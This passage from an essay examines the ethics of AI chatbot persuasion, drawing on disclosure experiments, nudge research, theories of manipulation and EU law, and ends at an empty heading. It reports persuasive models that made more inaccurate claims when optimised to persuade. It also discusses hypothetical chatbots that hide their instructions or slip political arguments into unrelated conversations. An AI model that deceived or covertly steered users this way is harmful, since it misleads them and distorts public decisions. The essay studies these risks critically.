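The researchers explain these results with the idea of *persuasion knowledge*, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. Over their lives, people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use. Recognising a tactic changes how people interpret it, so a compliment from a shop assistant, for example, starts to look like part of the sales pitch. They can then look for flaws in the argument, think of counterarguments, or trust the speaker less.

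To resist, people have to think of the persuader's purpose at the right time. A statement of intent prompts that thought, but a label saying only "AI" doesn't. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on awareness of persuasion and 0.49 points higher on arguing back in their heads than those who saw only the label, both on seven-point scales. They weren't significantly angrier, so they don't seem to have resisted simply because they resented being told what to think.

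Participants gave these answers after their final opinion, so those who hadn't changed their minds may have inferred that they had argued back. The transcripts are better evidence because they record what people did during the conversation. In the group that saw the intent disclosure, 15.5 percent used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with about 7 percent in each of the other groups. DiGiuseppe and Robison likewise found that people who read the stronger party warning wrote and argued more, and saw little sign that they stopped paying attention.

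Training might give people this knowledge before they meet a persuasive chatbot. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants played the part of a language model in training, choosing the next word and then the answers that people would rate highly. The control group watched a video about the history of AI. Participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no good reason, or recommended hotels. The training lowered the odds that the chatbot succeeded by 42 percent, but with only 274 participants the interval runs from 4 to 65 percent. The success rate also fell when the chatbot was asking for the charity donation, so the training may have made people warier of chatbots in general instead of better at spotting the dishonest one.

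All these designs differ from ordinary use in ways that could change the size of the effect. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had to spend at least ten seconds on the card and then exchange at least two rounds of messages. In real life, some people would ignore the card, and others would read it and close the window. People who see the same warning every day may stop noticing it. The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been unusually persuasive. They tested the disclosure only as a whole, and learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal may have put people off more than learning the goal itself.

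The results may also reflect demand effects. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may report less change in order to look independent. The experiments can't distinguish such underreporting from real resistance.

### Do nudges survive disclosure better?

Loewenstein and colleagues asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that records which treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. The researchers had already ticked answers that favoured either comfort or a longer life. Some participants learned about these defaults before filling in the form, and others only afterwards.

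Without advance warning, 46.9 percent of people chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2 percent when it wasn't, averaged over five treatments. With a warning, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 percent, so the effect of the default fell from about 17 percentage points to about 10. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the warning "did not significantly diminish" the default's effectiveness, but the estimated reduction is 43 percent, close to the halving that researchers found with chatbots.

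Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, tested disclosure with real money. In their experiment, 214 students in Rotterdam each received €10 and chose how much to give to a climate fund. Some of them saw a default of €8. According to the 2016 working paper, students gave €1.67 on average without a default and €3.24 with the default alone. They gave €2.49 when a message added that the default might influence them, €2.92 when it said that the default was meant to encourage higher contributions, and €2.85 when it said both.

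The table shows how much of each effect disappeared. The effect of a default is the difference between groups with different defaults or with no default, and the effect of a chatbot is the change in people's attitudes over the conversation.

| Study | What people learned | Effect without it | Effect with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | None |
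| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its purpose and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It favours the other party | 1.20 on a 0–4 scale | 0.86 | 28% |
| Loewenstein and colleagues | The form has defaults | 16.7 percentage points | 9.5 | 43% |
| Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues | The default may influence you | €1.57 | €0.82 | 48% |
| Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues | The default's purpose | €1.57 | €1.25 | 20% |
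| Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues | Both | €1.57 | €1.18 | 25% |

The Rotterdam experiment found no statistically significant differences between the disclosed and undisclosed defaults, but it was too small to show that disclosure leaves a default's effect intact. Each group had only about 40 students, and the difference between €3.24 and €2.49 has a standard error of about €0.65, so the data are compatible with the default losing none of its effect or all of it. Many people nonetheless cite the experiment as evidence that nudges can be open and still work.

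Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 effects from 23 publications and found that, on average, disclosure made nudges more effective at changing behaviour. In a 2023 version with 114 effects, *'Fear of the Light'?*, the average difference was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of disclosure, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.08. If disclosure usually halved a default's effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the difference would be about −0.2, far outside that interval.

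Results varied widely around this average, with disclosure strengthening some nudges and weakening others. Defaults account for 88 percent of the effects in the 2025 paper, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory, so we know little about disclosed reminders or cafeteria layouts. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) also challenges the general conclusion that transparency does not change the outcomes of nudges.

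Still, defaults probably withstand disclosure better than persuasive chatbots do. One plausible reason is that a default saves people just as much effort when they know its purpose. Openness can also make a default look like advice, as De Marco and Douglas note. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that people complied more with online defaults when whoever set them proactively disclosed them. A chatbot's case for a policy relies more on people trusting that it has chosen its facts fairly, and telling them it was instructed to persuade undermines that trust.

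### What a halved effect shows

The halving shows that many people can resist a persuasive model to some extent, and that part of its usual influence depends on people not thinking about its aim. The control group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already had a clue to that aim, because the researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Disclosure might reduce a chatbot's influence more if the chatbot had otherwise seemed neutral.

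When people were told the model's purpose, about half of its persuasive effect remained. Some of the remaining effect may be because people forgot or never read the disclosure, since only 79 percent correctly recalled it at the end. If the disclosure worked only on those who recalled it, it reduced the effect on them by about 8.6 points, which would leave around a third of the original shift.

It is tempting to treat the remaining shift as failed resistance. But a reasonable person who knows that a speaker is an advocate shouldn't ignore everything the speaker says. Suppose that each study of a policy has a two-in-three chance of a favourable result if the policy works and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't. You start out thinking it 50 percent likely that the policy works. If a neutral source picks one study at random and it is favourable, your estimate should rise to 67 percent. Now suppose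 the source is an advocate who has read three studies and will show you a favourable one if there is one. The advocate is more likely to have something to show you if the policy works, by a ratio of

$$\frac{1-(1/3)^3}{1-(2/3)^3} = \frac{26}{19} \approx 1.37$$

Your estimate should therefore rise to 58 percent. Learning that the source is an advocate has cut the rational change of mind by slightly more than half, from about 17 points to about eight. Because the remaining change is rational, it is not a failure to resist persuasion.

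The right discount depends on how much material the advocate had to choose from. With ten studies instead of three, an advocate would almost always find a favourable one, so your estimate should rise by less than half a point. A language model can draw on an enormous number of facts, which is a reason to discount any single one heavily. But some arguments are good whoever makes them, and a user can ask a chatbot for the evidence on the other side. We can't tell from the average shift in an experiment whether people applied the right discount.

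The half of the effect that disappeared may also have been legitimate influence. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the model had instructions to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among economists. Among people who strongly held a misconception, 34 percent of those who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who read the stronger party warning. If the economists are right, the warning kept some people from correcting a mistaken belief.

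A better experiment would vary the quality of the arguments as well as whether people are told the model's purpose. This would show whether disclosure helps people reject weak or misleading arguments while still accepting good ones, or only makes them discount both equally out of suspicion.

Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021), in *To follow or not to follow the herd?*, propose using disclosure as a test of legitimacy. If people keep following a nudge when they know how it works, this signals that they don't object to the choice it favours. If it works only when hidden, governments shouldn't use it. The second half is close to Thaler and Sunstein's publicity condition. The first half is too generous, because people can follow a default they know about and dislike if they never get round to changing it. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) make a related point in their title, *Nudging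 against consent is effective but lowers welfare*.

The test result for persuasive chatbots is mixed, since about half of their effect survives disclosure. Participants who were told the campaign's intent rated its methods as less acceptable than other participants did and supported stronger penalties for it. But their average acceptability rating was still about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. A campaign that disclosed its intent could therefore lose much of its influence without most people condemning it.

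### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The experiments suggest that this will do little to weaken political persuasion by chatbots that users already recognise as AI. The rule may still be useful against chatbots that pass as human. If a chatbot is nearly twice as persuasive when people think it is human, as in the COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the rule could remove much of that advantage.

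Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a chatbot's operator to reveal that it has instructions to persuade, which position it favours, or who is paying. Another part of the Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say this regulation doesn't cover chatbots, and suggest it as a model for rules that would.

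An intent disclosure is easiest to require of a campaign whose chatbot has one aim and written instructions. The disclosure depends on the operator telling the truth, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that it should be binding and open to audit. But a general-purpose assistant may favour one side because of how its developer trained it, and there may be no instruction to quote. Anyone can give the general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested without knowing a particular model's purpose. That warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall, although both experiments measured trust immediately after a single conversation.

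## Is strong persuasion acceptable if it works by giving reasons?

A teacher who convinces every pupil in a class with a sound proof wrongs none of them. A doctor who shows a patient an X-ray of a broken wrist will almost always overturn the patient's belief that it's only a sprain. If these influences are acceptable, strength alone can't make an influence wrong, and its acceptability depends on how it works. A weak influence that exploits inattention could be worse than a strong argument, as Hausman and Welch's objection to nudges implies.

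Many ethicists would say yes. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's observation that the standard analysis in bioethics has considered rational persuasion "always permissible", because it appeals to people's capacity for reason. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats offering reasons on moral questions as an essential way of recognising someone's rational agency. But this argument excuses a persuasive chatbot only if giving people reasons is always acceptable and reasons are what change their minds, and both claims are open to doubt.

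### What counts as manipulation?

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why the obvious definition, influence that bypasses reason, doesn't work well. If "bypassing" means avoiding thought altogether, as people imagine subliminal messages do, the definition excludes guilt trips, which victims think about a great deal. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition includes dressing up for a job interview.

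Two cases help to compare the alternatives. In one, an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan by default and sends them a letter explaining how to opt out. In the other, a chatbot follows instructions to argue for a policy using facts and evidence. The person it argues with for ten minutes knows it is an AI but doesn't know about the instructions.

The philosopher Robert Noggle considers manipulation a kind of trickery. In his account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions faulty by the manipulator's own standards, for example by getting the person to believe something false, feel undeserved guilt or dwell on something irrelevant. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls this the most influential account, though he rejects it.

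An employer who sincerely thinks that staff should join the plan isn't manipulating them in Noggle's sense, but an employer is manipulating them if it picks an overpriced fund for the commission, knowing that they will take the default as advice. The chatbot is harder to judge, because it isn't clear that a language model regards anything as faulty. We could look instead at the person who wrote its instructions. If that person believes in the policy and wants the chatbot to argue for it accurately, there is no manipulation, even if the chatbot gets its facts wrong.

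Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the resulting belief or reason is *in fact* faulty. On their account, a false statistic could make a conversation manipulative even if nobody involved knew it was false. This difference matters a lot for chatbots but little for human liars, who know when they are lying.

Sunstein, in *The Ethics of Nudging*, counts an influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. A default that works because people don't open the letter hardly engages that capacity. The chatbot gives its user arguments and answers objections, so it does better by this standard, unless "sufficiently" means the user must be able to evaluate the chatbot's claims. Sunstein also thinks manipulation is sometimes justified, so a manipulative default could still be a good policy.

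In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions, and the target couldn't easily become aware of it. They think that nutrition labels aren't manipulative and that putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is. The pension default falls in between, because the letter reveals the rule but many employees won't notice that procrastination keeps them in the plan. However, the default uses procrastination to correct a problem that procrastination causes, and the paper distinguishes exploiting a weakness from trying to rectify it.

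The chatbot's user can see every argument but not the instructions behind them. Some philosophers think manipulation depends on hidden intentions. On their view, a chatbot that poses as a neutral adviser is clearly manipulative, and honestly disclosing its purpose would end the manipulation even though much of the effect would remain. The encyclopedia's objection is that people can manipulate openly, as when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone. Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure explain nagging better, but neither the employer nor the chatbot puts much pressure on anyone.

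None of these definitions includes the size of the effect. Under all of them, a default that moves one person in 100 could be unacceptable and a conversation that moves 50 in 100 could be acceptable, as we would expect from the argument about proofs and X-rays.

### Nudges that give reasons

Levy (2019) argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that a well-designed nudge gives people a reason, and that the mental processes that respond to it exist to respond to reasons of that kind. People can respond to a reason without consciously thinking about it. On this view, critics and defenders of nudging are both wrong when they agree, as they often do, that nudges bypass people's reasoning.

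One of Levy's examples is a study of lung specialists. When researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54 percent said yes. When other specialists read that the scan had already been ordered but not yet done, 71 percent let it go ahead. The researchers saw this as a bias, since the clinical facts were the same in both cases. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is itself evidence about whether the patient needs a scan.

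He thinks that pension defaults work similarly, as implicit recommendations. Following a recommendation is often sensible, particularly for someone too busy or tired to study the options. It sometimes leads to mistakes, as when candidates listed first on a ballot get a few extra votes even though officials drew the order by lot. But people who reason carefully also reach bad conclusions when someone lies to them, and we don't say that the lie bypasses their reasoning.

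This explanation is convincing for the doctors, and probably for many pension defaults. But Sunstein and Thaler suspect that some professors would have lost the parking form in their offices, and it doesn't explain them, because losing a form is no reason to overpay for parking. We could tell the two explanations apart by telling people that a coin toss had set their default. If the default kept most of its effect, people couldn't be treating it mainly as advice.

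Levy also discusses "nudges to reason" in the earlier *Nudges in a post-truth world*, meaning changes in presentation that make people more responsive to genuine evidence, such as having a source they trust report it. Critics can object that evidence is equally good whoever reports it, so choosing the messenger still exploits a non-rational feature of the audience. But without a messenger they trust, the audience may ignore good evidence.

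If Levy is right, we can't assume that a default is worse than an argument merely because it is a nudge. A bad default wrongs people in the same way as a bad argument, by giving them a poor reason. His view also means that to judge whether a chatbot's persuasion is acceptable, we need to know whether the reasons it gave were good, not just whether it engaged someone's reasoning.

### Reasons that nobody asked for

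Giving someone good reasons can still be disrespectful. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, Tsai (2014) argues that offering reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of the person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make. Suppose Maya tells her brother that she is leaving her job to open a bakery. He doubts that she can think it through, so he sends her a new statistic about failed restaurants every morning. The statistics are accurate and relevant, but Maya could reasonably feel insulted.

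*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, agrees that rational persuasion can be wrong, but says this is because it goes against the person's will. On this view, the main problem is that Maya doesn't want the statistics, whatever her brother thinks of her judgement. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is paternalistic about knowledge, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of their own understanding.

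Tsai's conditions could apply to a health agency whose chatbot corrects people's beliefs about vaccines. Even if the chatbot itself distrusts no one, the officials who deploy it might. But someone who asks the chatbot for the evidence has invited the argument, so it hardly seems intrusive.

The conditions don't fit a company that slips arguments for its favourite policy into unrelated conversations, because it isn't acting for the user's good. The objection based on the user's will fits better, since someone who wants help with a cover letter hasn't agreed to a debate about basic income. Both objections concern the relationship between the persuader and the listener, so they would remain even if the argument were flawless.

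### What makes the models persuasive?

There is good evidence that the models' influence depends a lot on the information they give, and they don't seem to succeed mainly by playing on people's feelings. In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested eight instructions, and telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience, did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

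The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims the models made in about 91,000 conversations. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers in a test sample. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 percent among models that AI companies had trained for release.

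The debating experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues support the same conclusion. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The model limited to human length and speed made about 12, and it only matched the coached debaters in persuasiveness. Listeners rated the limited model's arguments about 12 points weaker than those of the unrestricted models, and their ratings of how much they had learned were lower by a similar amount. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

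Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The estimated difference in effect between humans and models that made the same number of claims was only about a point. Including the slowed model in the analysis changed the direction of the difference, but the estimate was indistinguishable from zero either way.

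Still, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed model made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better. The slowdown also changed several things at once, including message length and the wait between messages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims.

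Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest three explanations for why more claims might persuade more people, but their data don't show which is right. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. People are responding to reasons in the first two explanations, but in the third the number of arguments matters much more than their content.

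An experiment could test this by adding true but irrelevant claims to some conversations. If the added claims made people more likely to agree, they would be responding partly to the number of claims.

People may also defer to the machine's apparent authority, a possibility raised in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026). Someone who imagines that a chatbot draws on all available knowledge may accept its conclusion without examining the argument. This probably happens sometimes, but in transcripts of the conspiracy conversations, some people dismiss the chatbot as naive. Deference to machines also can't easily explain the average effect, because chatbots have been at least as persuasive in experiments that presented them as human.

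### Are the reasons true?

In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker with web search rated 81 percent of the models' claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the instruction that made the strongest models most persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
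|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Training had a similar effect. The share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for the more persuasive March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version. For openly available models, choosing the reply that a second model predicted would be most persuasive also reduced accuracy by about two points.

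With the most persuasive combinations of methods, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. In the average condition, it made 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. People in the most persuasive conditions therefore received about 16 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones, compared with about five and one in the average condition.

The falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

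The trade-off doesn't seem inevitable either. Training openly available models on successful past conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by about five percentage points without making the models less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

Listeners were very bad at noticing when their partner's claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and their answers correlated at only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy explained about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Errors by the automated fact-checker would weaken this correlation somewhat, but probably not enough to hide a strong ability to spot falsehoods. People who heard inaccurate claims were also just as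 likely to feel they had learned a lot.

The number of accurate claims explained 75 percent of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the total number of claims explained 89 percent. With only 13 groups, this gap could be due to chance. By a standard approximation, the 75 percent figure is compatible with true values from about 36 to 92 percent. But in a further analysis, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, as we would expect if listeners can't tell them apart.

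Unlike a sound proof, a model's argument can also convince people of something false, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found with conspiracy theories. A large change of mind is therefore poor evidence that someone has heard good reasons. The listeners weren't necessarily irrational, though, since it may be reasonable to believe a plausible statistic from a fluent source even if the statistic is invented.

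### More claims than anyone can check

An unrestricted model in the debating experiments made 37 checkable claims in about 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, including the time the listener spent typing. Spending two minutes checking each claim would take 74 minutes. This raises the question of whether the model was giving people reasons or overwhelming their judgement.

In defence of the models, people routinely accept claims they haven't checked, such as those in textbooks, and removing facts from a textbook wouldn't make it more respectful of its readers. Listeners could also question the model or leave after two exchanges. The models' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue, who had the most to learn.

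But the same people were the least able to spot a mistake. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe rational persuasion as offering reasons that people can think about and evaluate. If claims arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them, the listener has to rely mostly on an impression that there is a lot to be said for one side. If a person made 37 claims in 15 minutes and a third of them were false, it would be a weak defence to say that the listener was free to look them up.

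The comparison with a textbook depends on how its author chose the facts. Readers can reasonably trust a textbook they haven't checked if the author and editors tried to remove whatever was false. A chatbot that picks each reply because another model predicts it will change the user's mind has no such safeguard. The philosopher Moti Gorin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and he says it needn't bypass anyone's rationality. By this definition, the chatbot's operator could manipulate even users who think carefully about everything it tells them. The charge would be weaker if the operator also rejected replies that failed a fact-check, though a selection of true claims can still mislead.

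Even if the flood of claims is objectionable, it accounts for only part of the models' influence. The slowed model, which matched the coached debaters, still kept about ten of the 14 points. Most listeners still wouldn't check twelve claims in a quarter of an hour, but anyone who objects to the slowed model for that reason has to explain why many similar arguments between people are acceptable.

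## Can the ethics of nudging guide persuasion of a whole public?

The ethics of nudging can guide part of how a campaign persuades a whole public. Its conditions give the campaign good reasons to be open about its methods and to leave people free to refuse. But these conditions concern the effect on each person being influenced, and a campaign that changes the result of a vote also affects people it never tried to persuade. An influence too weak to matter much to any one person can also change a national result if it reaches everyone.

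### Weak influence on many people

Suppose a country of 10 million people is about to vote on a basic income. An open campaign persuades 5 percent of them to have one conversation with a chatbot that argues for its side. Alternatively, the company behind a chatbot that everyone uses has it slip arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks. In the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, the open conversation changed the result of a hypothetical ballot by 21 percentage points, and the hidden arguments changed it by one. The number of minds changed is

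$$\text{minds changed} = N \times r \times \Delta \times k$$

where *N* is the population, *r* the share of people reached, Δ the effect on those people, and *k* the share of that effect left on the day of the vote.

| | People reached | Effect on them | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation, vote the same day | 500,000 | 21 points | 105,000 |
| Open conversation, vote five weeks later | 500,000 | 8 points | 40,000 |
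| Open conversation, vote ten months later | 500,000 | 3 points | 15,000 |
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 10,000,000 | 1 point | 100,000 |

An influence that is about a twentieth as strong per person but reaches twenty times as many people changes almost as many minds. If 100,000 people changed sides in an evenly split vote, the result would be 51 to 49 percent.

The estimate of 100,000 people for the hidden arguments is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the one-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the hidden arguments could have persuaded 370,000 people, had no effect, or moved 160,000 people the other way. The range for the open conversation is much narrower, from about 85,000 to 125,000 people.

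The figures for later votes are also rough, because their rates of fading come from other studies. The five-week figure assumes that 38 percent of the effect remains, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and the ten-month figure assumes 14 percent, as in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiment. A campaign would lose less of its effect if it held its conversations in the last week before the vote. The effect of the hidden arguments might fade too, but the company could keep making them.

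Most campaigns would struggle to reach 5 percent of a country. When Chen and colleagues offered people a dollar to have a political conversation, less than 1 percent accepted. At that rate, the open campaign would change only about 19,000 minds.

The illustration also assumes that persuasion works equally well in both directions. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, while a real campaign pushes everyone the same way. The open conversation moved opponents of basic income by 0.22 standard deviations and supporters by 0.42. The hidden arguments moved opponents by 0.057 and supporters by 0.022. So for a company promoting basic income to its opponents, an open conversation would be only about four times as strong as hidden arguments, and the company would have to hold one with about a quarter of opponents to match the effect of showing hidden arguments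 to all of them. The estimates for the hidden arguments are too imprecise to put much weight on this comparison, but it shows how much the answer can depend on who is being persuaded and in which direction.

### When the aim is public opinion

Libertarian paternalism's test is whether people are better off by their own judgement. This test is harder to apply to voting than to choosing a pension plan, because someone who ends up in the wrong plan bears most of the loss, while nearly all the harm from voting for the wrong policy falls on other people. A persuaded voter may be glad she changed her mind, but we can't conclude from this that her neighbours are better off. They may also disagree with her about what would count as better.

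Freedom to opt out also protects people less when persuasion affects how a public votes. An employee who dislikes a default can leave the plan, but a citizen who closes the chat window can't opt out of a law that other people voted for after a chatbot persuaded them. Even if every user consented to the persuasion, the law would also apply to people who never used the chatbot.

In politics, then, it matters whether opponents can find out about an argument and answer it. They can answer a television advertisement because they can see it, but they can't easily answer a million private conversations. A strong persuader also makes the contest less equal if only one side has it. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, 48 percent of listeners who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the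 group of persuaders.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe two ways this could concentrate power. The actors with the most money may get the best models. Even if everyone gets them, power may go to the companies that build them, which can decide which positions a model will argue for. The researchers add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

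Persuaders can shift more votes when one group controls them all than when they act independently. Suppose 100 independent groups can each move 1,000 votes, and each picks a side by tossing a coin. Their efforts mostly cancel out, and the typical net change is √100 × 1,000, or 10,000 votes. If one company controls all 100 persuaders, it can move 100,000 votes toward the side it chooses. Real groups don't choose sides at random, and rich ones often agree, but many persuaders with different opinions still offer some protection that a single controller doesn't.

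### Hypernudges and choice engines

Two legal scholars have extended the idea of nudging to computers and reached very different conclusions. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, describes systems that use data about people to continually rearrange the options they see. She compares a speed hump, which slows every vehicle in the same way, ambulances included, with Google Maps, which gives each driver a different route and works out a new one if the driver ignores it. Search rankings and social media feeds adapt similarly. Users are free to ignore these systems, so they are nudges, but Yeung considers them extraordinarily powerful because they are personal, constantly updated and able to affect millions of people at once.

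Yeung doubts that users' consent can make such influence legitimate. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and one estimate she cites is that reading all of them would take a person 244 hours a year. Even a user who has agreed to share data hasn't agreed to be deceived. She imagines a social network whose terms announce that its feed favours certain candidates. Users who stayed might count as having consented, but she replies that most wouldn't have read the terms and that people find such services very hard to give up.

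Sunstein (2024) is more hopeful about the same abilities. In *Brave New World?*, he proposes "choice engines", which ask people about their situation and goals and then recommend, say, a car or a pension plan. A choice engine could point out that a car costing $800 more would save its owner $8,000 on fuel over ten years, a saving many buyers overlook because they give too little weight to the future.

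Sunstein mainly argues that the average effect of a nudge doesn't show whether it makes people better off. Calorie labels, for example, seem to influence people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. An engine that knew more about each person could help those who need it and leave the others alone. He warns that a badly informed or self-interested designer could use the same tool to exploit people, and that the law will have to guard against deception and manipulation. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) again argues that such engines can respect people's autonomy as long as people remain largely free to choose.

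An essay on the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* page replies that letting people opt out isn't enough. The engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, but the engine or its designer will decide what counts as a bias. The essay also argues that people who let an engine choose for them for years will lose the judgement they need to disagree with it. The evidence for this prediction comes from studies of students and programmers, not of people getting advice on what to choose.

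Yeung worries about personalisation, while Sunstein wants to use it. Both could easily overestimate how much it adds to political persuasion, since personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive in the largest British study. Yeung's point about scale is stronger because it doesn't depend on a large effect per person.

Choice engines are harder to apply to politics because Sunstein's examples are mostly purchases and savings, where the buyer supplies the goal. An engine that matched voters with a party based on their stated views would still fit. But a model used to change those views has no independent goal from the voter to serve, and calling it a choice engine would hide the disagreement about whose goal it serves.

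### Do the conditions on nudging carry over?

One could hold that the ethical standards for nudging apply unchanged to persuading a whole public. On this view, a campaign may use a persuasive model if people can decline, if the campaign would defend its methods in public, and if it sincerely aims at people's good. The best argument for this view is consistency. We don't forbid a speech for winning over half its audience, and it seems arbitrary to forbid the same words because a machine wrote them. The usual defences of nudging also don't require its effects to be small.

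One reply is that two of the three conditions are much weaker safeguards in politics. Someone who declines a conversation can still be affected by laws that other people's conversations influence, and people disagree about their common good. The condition of public defence applies better because it was originally about governments and citizens, but it doesn't ensure that users know what a chatbot is for.

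Others would keep the conditions and make them stricter as influence grows. In *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy*, a master's thesis in political science, Fritzen (2023) argues that AI nudging threatens autonomy more than ordinary nudging does. An ordinary nudge is supposed to affect only quick, automatic reactions, but AI can also influence how people deliberate, often without their noticing. Fritzen concludes that the state has a duty to regulate AI nudging.

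Influencing how people deliberate can't be objectionable in itself, because every good argument does that. A better reason for stricter conditions is that mistakes can do more harm when they reach more people. A few dozen people hear a canvasser get a statistic wrong, but the same mistake by a model with 10 million users can change a national vote. So a campaign might have to tell every user what its model is for, check the model's claims, and let outsiders audit it, with more checking for models that can reach more people.

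It is hard to say what should trigger the stricter rules. A rule based on the effect per person would miss the hidden arguments in the illustration, while one based on the total effect would also cover a popular newspaper column. The difficulty is smaller if size determines only how much a campaign has to check and disclose, not whether it may speak, because few people would object much if a widely read columnist had to get the facts right.

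A more radical view is that persuading a public needs a different ethics, based on whether the influence is manipulative and whether the resulting decision is democratically legitimate. Yeung comes closest to this view, because she judges hypernudges by liberal democratic principles and thinks individual consent can't settle whether they are acceptable. The best argument for it is that people who lose a vote have reason to accept the result if they could hear the other side's case and answer it. The losing side has less reason to accept the result if a company won the vote through conversations they couldn't see, even if every argument was sound and every user was content.

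Critics can answer that politics has never met this standard. Rich donors pay for advertisements, newspaper owners choose sides, and much campaigning is misleading. If those defects don't make an election illegitimate, it isn't clear why a chatbot should. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues make the related point that the effect of AI persuasion depends on whether it is more or less accurate than what it replaces. Still, many countries limit campaign spending and require advertisers to name themselves because of these defects. A standard that politics often fails to meet can still help people decide what to allow next.

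### A campaign to stop a catastrophe

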